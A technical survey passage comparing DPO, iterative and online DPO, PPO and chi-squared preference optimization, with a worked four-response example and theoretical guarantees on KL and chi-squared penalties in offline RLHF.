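DP3O closed about half the gap between DPO and iterative DPO, which roughly measures how much the separate reward model contributes. The other half presumably comes from training on the policy's own responses, which Zhang and colleagues accept also matters. DP3O did worse when they used an implicit reward as its teacher, so softer labels alone don't explain the improvement. With 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, DP3O beat DPO by 2.5 and 1.1 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2's length-corrected win rate, and the two were level on MT-Bench. The advantage may therefore be smaller for larger models.

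Iterative DPO also had drawbacks. Its win rate was 41.2% after one round and 61.8% after two, still below ordinary DPO. With 45% of the labels flipped, it ended far worse than the other methods. The reward model's labels are then close to random, but iterative DPO still treats them as certain and trains on the pairs with the largest predicted difference.

Online DPO generates new preference pairs at every training step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a compromise because it needs a reward model but not PPO's value network. It has also outperformed offline DPO in image generation. In *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), the generator trained with online DPO had a higher win rate on all five metrics, by 3 to 19 percentage points.

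*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) reports a larger difference for protein structures, scored by their similarity to a target, where 1 is a perfect match. Online DPO averaged 0.71 with 1,000 evaluations, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 however many it used. This experiment is closer to collecting new human labels than to using a fixed reward model, because the online method could get fresh scores for its latest outputs.

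### Cost, stability and current use

PPO keeps four networks in memory and has to generate text throughout training. DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy. Because the stored responses never change, a developer can compute the reference probabilities in advance and then train with a single network. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, DPO took about a third as long as iterative DPO. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes DPO as more stable to train and much simpler to implement. Rafailov and colleagues got their DPO results with almost no tuning, whereas PPO's results in Xu and colleagues' experiments depended heavily on implementation details.

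These savings matter most to teams that lack the resources to maintain a full reinforcement learning system, or that want to train many variants of a model, as PLURAL did for different countries. Olmo 3 and xGen-small, both open models released in 2025, used DPO.

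## Whether the KL penalty is enough

PPO and DPO both rely on the KL penalty to stop the policy from exploiting errors in a reward learned from stored comparisons. Huang and colleagues argue that the penalty is too weak for this and propose a stronger one. Other theorists have proved that a policy with a KL penalty can learn quickly without any pessimism. These results appear to conflict because they make different assumptions about the data and mostly measure success differently.

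### An example with four responses

Huang and colleagues argue from an example with one prompt, four possible responses and n comparisons. Their example is purely numerical, but the responses could be explanations of the moon landing. The table shows the example for n = 10, including the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective at two values of β.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Fitted reward | Optimum at β = 0.217 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
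|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Brilliant | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.005 | Below 0.001 |
| Misleading | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| Off-topic | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | Below 0.001 |
| Average true reward | 0.30 | | | 0.24 | 0.03 |

The learner knows that one rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. Ten comparisons contain 20 responses, so there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that neither rare response appears. Both candidate rewards then fit the data equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one, in which case the policy trained on that reward ends up worse than the reference policy.

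At β = 0.217, the penalty multiplies the plain response's weight by 10 and the misleading one's by 100. The misleading response starts out a tenth as common, so the two end up equally common. With a smaller β, the misleading response becomes the more common one. DPO would return the same policies if its policy class matched the two candidate rewards.

No method could reliably find the brilliant response without data on it. But a policy that always writes the plain response has a true reward of 0.5 and a coverage coefficient of only 2, so it is reasonable to expect a method to match it.

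The example also produces the falling probabilities that researchers have seen in DPO. The data contain only the plain and off-topic responses. Both lose probability to a response that nobody compared, even though the plain one is clearly better than the off-topic one.

### Why a larger β doesn't solve the problem

A larger β helps at first. With n = 10 comparisons, the true reward peaks at about 0.34 when β is near 0.55. For larger n, Huang and colleagues set the probability of each rare response to 1/(2n), so the chance of missing both stays near 13%. The KL penalty fails when β is at most 1/(2 ln n). On this prompt alone, twice that value, 1/ln n, would be enough to bring the policy close to the plain response as n grows.

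The full proof therefore adds another prompt, on which a large β worsens the policy. The reference policy writes the best response half the time, and that response is better than the others by only a small amount ζ. The KL-penalized policy writes it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ζ/β)). If ζ = 1/(2 ln n) and β ≥ ζ, this probability is at most about 73%, so the policy's expected reward is below the best possible by at least about 27% of ζ.

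A small β therefore lets the policy exploit the wrong reward on one prompt, and a large β keeps it too close to the reference policy on the other. With constant probability, the shortfall in true reward is at least a constant divided by ln n for any β, where n is the number of comparisons. Halving an error of this size requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. If the error shrank as 1/√n, halving it would require only 40,000 comparisons.

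One proposed remedy adds to DPO a supervised loss that is lower when the policy keeps the reference policy's responses probable. Earlier papers proved that this works as a form of pessimism when the class of rewards is convex, meaning that any average of two candidate rewards is also a candidate, but neural networks don't satisfy this condition. The remedy fails in Huang and colleagues' example because the reference policy generates the two rare responses equally often, so the supervised loss doesn't favor the right policy over the wrong one.

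### A penalty that tracks the reward error

Huang and colleagues replace KL divergence with χ² divergence,

D_χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · E_ref[(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1)²],

where E_ref averages over the reference policy's responses. This equals (C^π − 1)/2, so the penalty charges a policy directly for its coverage coefficient.

The coverage coefficient limits how wrong the fitted reward can be on a policy's responses. Let e(x, y) be the error in the fitted reward, ignoring constants that cancel in comparisons, and let ε² be its mean square over the reference policy's responses. Then

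E_π|e| = E_ref[(π/π_ref) · |e|] ≤ √(E_ref[(π/π_ref)²]) · ε = √(C^π) · ε.

The inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz, and the last step holds because averaging (π/π_ref)² over the reference policy is the same as averaging π/π_ref over π.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and a policy always writes the same response. If the reference policy writes that response once in 100 times, the response's reward can be wrong by up to 0.1. If the reference policy writes it only once in 10,000 times, the reward can be wrong by up to 1. The possible error is ten times larger in the second case and the coverage coefficient is a hundred times larger, rising from 100 to 10,000, but the KL divergence only doubles, from 4.6 to 9.2 nats.

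The χ² penalty therefore always eventually outgrows the error as C increases. After subtracting the penalty, a policy can gain at most √C · ε − βC/2 from an overrated reward, which never exceeds ε²/(2β). This is how the penalty acts as pessimism without an explicit estimate of the uncertainty in each reward.

### One changed line in DPO

A developer could use the χ² penalty with a separate reward model and PPO. Huang and colleagues instead build it into DPO and call the result χ²-preference optimization (χPO). DPO's implicit reward is β · ln z, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). χPO uses

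β · (z + ln z).

The rest of the DPO loss stays the same, except that χPO clips the margin between the two responses to a fixed range.

The new formula comes from penalizing both χ² divergence, which gives the term z, and KL divergence, which gives ln z. With χ² divergence alone, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and DPO's method of solving for the reward then fails. The KL term keeps every probability positive, and the theoretical guarantee is the same for any positive KL weight no larger than the χ² weight.

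χPO behaves much like DPO for a response that has become less probable, where z is below 1. For a response that has become much more probable, z is much larger than ln z. If training makes each token of a 100-token response 5% more probable, ln z is 4.9 but z is about 131. The policy can therefore fit a large reward with a much smaller change in probability than under DPO. When rewards range from 0 to R, the KL penalty lets the best policy multiply a response's reference probability by up to e^(R/β), while the mixed penalty limits the factor to roughly 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

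In the four-response example, the mixed penalty gives much better results from the same wrong reward.

| Penalty | β | Probability of the misleading response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.217 | 48% | 0.24 |
| KL and χ² | 0.217 | 15% | 0.36 |
| KL | 0.1 | 94% | 0.03 |
| KL and χ² | 0.1 | 26% | 0.36 |

The comparison is biased toward the mixed penalty, which is stronger at the same β. With the best β for each, the true reward is about 0.37 for the mixed penalty and 0.34 for the KL penalty, so the advantage at n = 10 is small. The mixed penalty is much less sensitive to the choice of β, and its theoretical advantage grows with n.

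### The guarantee and its assumptions

Huang and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the χPO policy π̂ satisfies

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ constant · [√(C · s) + β · C + s/β], where s = V² · e^(4R) · ln(|Π|/δ)/n,

for every comparison policy π_c at once. J is the true reward, C is the coverage coefficient of π_c, and |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent. The term β · C is the cost of holding the policy back, and s/β is the cost of letting it exploit errors.

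The theorem assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that the policy class contains the best policy under the mixed penalty. It also assumes that no policy's implicit rewards for two responses to the same prompt differ by more than V. A developer can approximately enforce this last assumption by clipping.

The best β depends on C, which the developer doesn't know. Setting β proportional to 1/√n gives an error of order C/√n. The best β would reduce this to √(C/n), but Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find that value from data.

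The bound is useful for comparing methods but not for certifying a particular model. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so ln|Π| is about 11 billion, far more than the number of comparisons in any preference dataset. The factor e^(4R) is about 55 when rewards range from 0 to 1 and about 500 million when they range from 0 to 5. Viano and colleagues proved that this exponential dependence disappears when the data include accurate ratings of how much better the preferred response is.

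The guarantee also doesn't extend to cyclic preferences. Huang and colleagues constructed two problems in which the data cover an equilibrium policy well, yet every algorithm falls short by a fixed amount on at least one of them, no matter how many comparisons it has. Recognizing an equilibrium requires knowing how a policy does against other policies, including those whose responses are missing from the data. An iterated version of χPO works under the stronger condition that the data cover a nearly best reply to any policy.

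### Results on summarization

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summarizing Reddit posts. Both started from a 1-billion-parameter supervised model, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table shows average win rates over three runs, with standard errors.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
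| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

DPO and χPO perform similarly at DPO's usual setting, a β of 0.05 and one epoch. χPO does better with longer training or a weaker penalty, where DPO deteriorates badly, but χPO's win rate also fell after four epochs at the larger β.

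The χPO policies also had a much lower KL divergence from the reference policy at the same β. Some of the advantage may therefore come from staying closer to the reference policy, which a developer could also achieve by raising DPO's β. The experiment shows that χPO is easier to tune, but it is weaker evidence that a well-tuned χPO beats a well-tuned DPO. It also used only one small model and one task.

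### Fast learning with a KL penalty

One argument for the KL penalty is that penalized reward is less sensitive than true reward to small errors in the fitted reward. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) used this in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* to prove that about 1/ε comparisons are enough to come within ε of the best penalized reward. Earlier analyses needed about 1/ε².

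Their method collects comparisons in two rounds, so it isn't purely offline. People first compare the reference policy's responses, and the learner fits a reward and trains an intermediate policy. People then compare responses from that policy, and the learner refits the reward using all the data. In the four-response example at β = 0.217, the intermediate policy would write the misleading response about half the time, so the new comparisons would soon expose the mistake.

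The proof also needs strong coverage, meaning that any two candidate rewards that nearly agree on the reference policy's responses must nearly agree on every response. The constant D² is the largest squared disagreement on any response divided by the average squared disagreement over the reference policy's responses. In the four-response example, the candidate rewards differ by 1 on each rare response, and the average squared difference is 0.1, so D² is 10. The theorem requires about D²/β² comparisons in the first round, or roughly 210 here before other constants. With that many, each rare response would appear about 20 times and the learner would be very unlikely to confuse them.

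*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proved a 1/ε rate for purely offline data. "Greedy" here means using the fitted reward without correcting for uncertainty. The policy still samples from the KL-penalized optimum instead of always picking the top-scoring response.

The data need to cover only the reference policy, which is easy when that policy wrote the responses. This is enough because, with rewards between 0 and 1, the KL penalty keeps each response's probability under any candidate policy within a factor of e^(1/β) of its probability under the reference policy. Data that cover the reference policy therefore cover every candidate to some extent, but the number of comparisons in the theorem includes a factor of e^(2/β). This factor is 7.4 at β = 1 and about 3 × 10⁴³ at β = 0.02.

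Wu and colleagues tested the idea in simulations with six possible actions and β = 1. Greedy sampling did almost as well as methods that deliberately explore uncertain actions. These simulations collected new preferences throughout, and at β = 1 the exponential factor is small, so they don't show how the method behaves offline with a weak penalty.

### Combining the KL penalty with pessimism

A 2025 follow-up by Zhao and colleagues reached the 1/ε rate before the greedy result appeared, using only offline data and with no exponential factor. Their method subtracts an estimate of uncertainty from each fitted reward, then finds the best policy under the KL penalty as usual. The data need to cover only the policy with the highest penalized reward, whereas the 2024 paper required them to cover every response.

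The proof shows why underestimating rewards helps. The loss of penalized reward is at most 1/β times the average squared reward error under a policy between the best one and the learned one. When the errors can go either way, this intermediate policy may favor responses that the data cover poorly. But if the fitted reward is never too high, the responses it underrates most become less common as the policy moves from the best one to the learned one. The average squared error is then largest under the best policy, so the data only need to cover that policy.

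In the four-response example, the lowest plausible reward for each rare response is 0. With those rewards and the ordinary KL penalty, the policy's true reward is about 0.46 at β = 0.217 and 0.50 at β = 0.1, both higher than with the mixed penalty. The KL penalty does no harm here once the reward model stops overrating unfamiliar responses. But finding the lowest plausible reward requires estimating a neural network's uncertainty, which is difficult and which χPO avoids.

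The table compares the guarantees, leaving out logarithms, the size of the model class and factors that depend on the reward range. D*² is the version of D² that averages over the best penalized policy's responses.

| Method | New labels during training | What the data must cover | Type of reward | Comparisons for error ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, two rounds | Yes | Every response | Penalized | D²/β² + 1/(βε) |
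| KL penalty, greedy | No | Reference policy | Penalized | e^(2/β)/(βε) |
| KL penalty with pessimism | No | Best penalized policy | Penalized | D*²/(βε) |
| χPO | No | Comparison policy | True | C/ε² |

### Whether the results conflict

The greedy theorem agrees with Huang and colleagues' example when both are measured in true reward. A guarantee about penalized reward leaves an extra gap of up to β · KL(π_c ‖ π_ref) in true reward. For the policy that always writes the plain response, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. To keep this gap below 0.05, β must be at most about 0.07, which makes the factor e^(2/β) about a trillion. In general, the number of comparisons needed to reduce the error to ε grows exponentially with 1/ε, and Huang and colleagues' lower bound of a constant over ln n implies the same growth.

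The policy in the four-response example also has a low penalized reward, so the different criteria are only part of the explanation. At β = 0.217, its penalized reward is 0.04, compared with 0.30 for the reference policy and 0.51 for the best policy. This is consistent with the greedy theorem, which gives no guarantee for only ten comparisons at that β.

The example also implies that a better proof could not remove the exponential factor. For any small β, in a version of the example with n = e^(1/(2β)) comparisons, the greedy policy writes the misleading response about half the time whenever it picks the wrong reward. At β = 0.02, that is about 70 billion comparisons. The example doesn't predict InstructGPT's behavior at the same β, because InstructGPT's rewards had a different scale and its training probably stopped far from the optimum.

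Guarantees based on a KL ball, such as Song and colleagues' result for PPO, have the same difficulty. They depend on C_ball, the largest ratio of trained to reference probability inside that ball. In their 2024 paper, Zhao and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons needed for penalized reward from about C_ball²/ε² to C_ball/(βε), again with two rounds of labels.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the ball's radius of 2/β allows C_ball to be as large as e^(2/β), the same factor as in the greedy theorem. In the four-response example at β = 0.217, the radius is 9.2 nats. A policy that always writes the misleading response is only 3.0 nats from the reference policy, so the ball excludes no policy.

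A policy can have a small KL divergence from the reference policy and still make some texts vastly more likely. Suppose a policy writes a particular text 1% of the time and the reference policy writes it with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. The ratio is 10³⁸, but if the policy otherwise matches the reference, the divergence is only about 0.9 nats, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over the policy's outputs and only 1% of them are this text. A guarantee that holds within a KL ball is therefore informative only if the reference policy already gives reasonable probability to anything the trained policy might write.

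The results for the χ² penalty also differ between penalized reward and true reward. In their 2025 follow-up, Zhao and colleagues proved that with this penalty a learner can come within ε of the best penalized reward using about 1/(βε) comparisons, with no pessimism and no coverage condition. They attribute this to the penalty's strength, which keeps both the best policy and the learned one close to the reference. Coverage matters again for true reward, where the error is of order 1/(βn) + β · C. The best β makes this √(C/n), which matches Huang and colleagues' rate. The advantage of χ² over KL is that as β shrinks, the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/β instead of exponentially.

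### Results from 2026

Newer work has mostly confirmed that pessimism avoids the exponential factor. Ji and colleagues proved that, in their small version of the problem, no algorithm can improve on the pessimistic method's worst-case error by more than logarithmic factors, whether the penalty is strong or weak. With a strong penalty, the learner has to accurately estimate the rewards of many responses, because the best policy gives all of them some probability. With a weak penalty, the problem is nearly the same as maximizing true reward.

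*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends the 1/ε rate to a penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference policy's responses. The earlier proof used a property that this divergence lacks, so the new proof uses pessimism differently. The result still requires coverage of only one policy.

Leaving out pessimism does more harm in tasks with several steps. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* studies a method that learns the value of each action from stored data. Without pessimism, the method reaches the 1/ε rate, but the number of samples it needs includes a factor of e^(H(H+1)/β) for a task with H steps. With five steps and β = 1, this factor is about 10¹³. Adding pessimism removes the factor and keeps the 1/ε rate.
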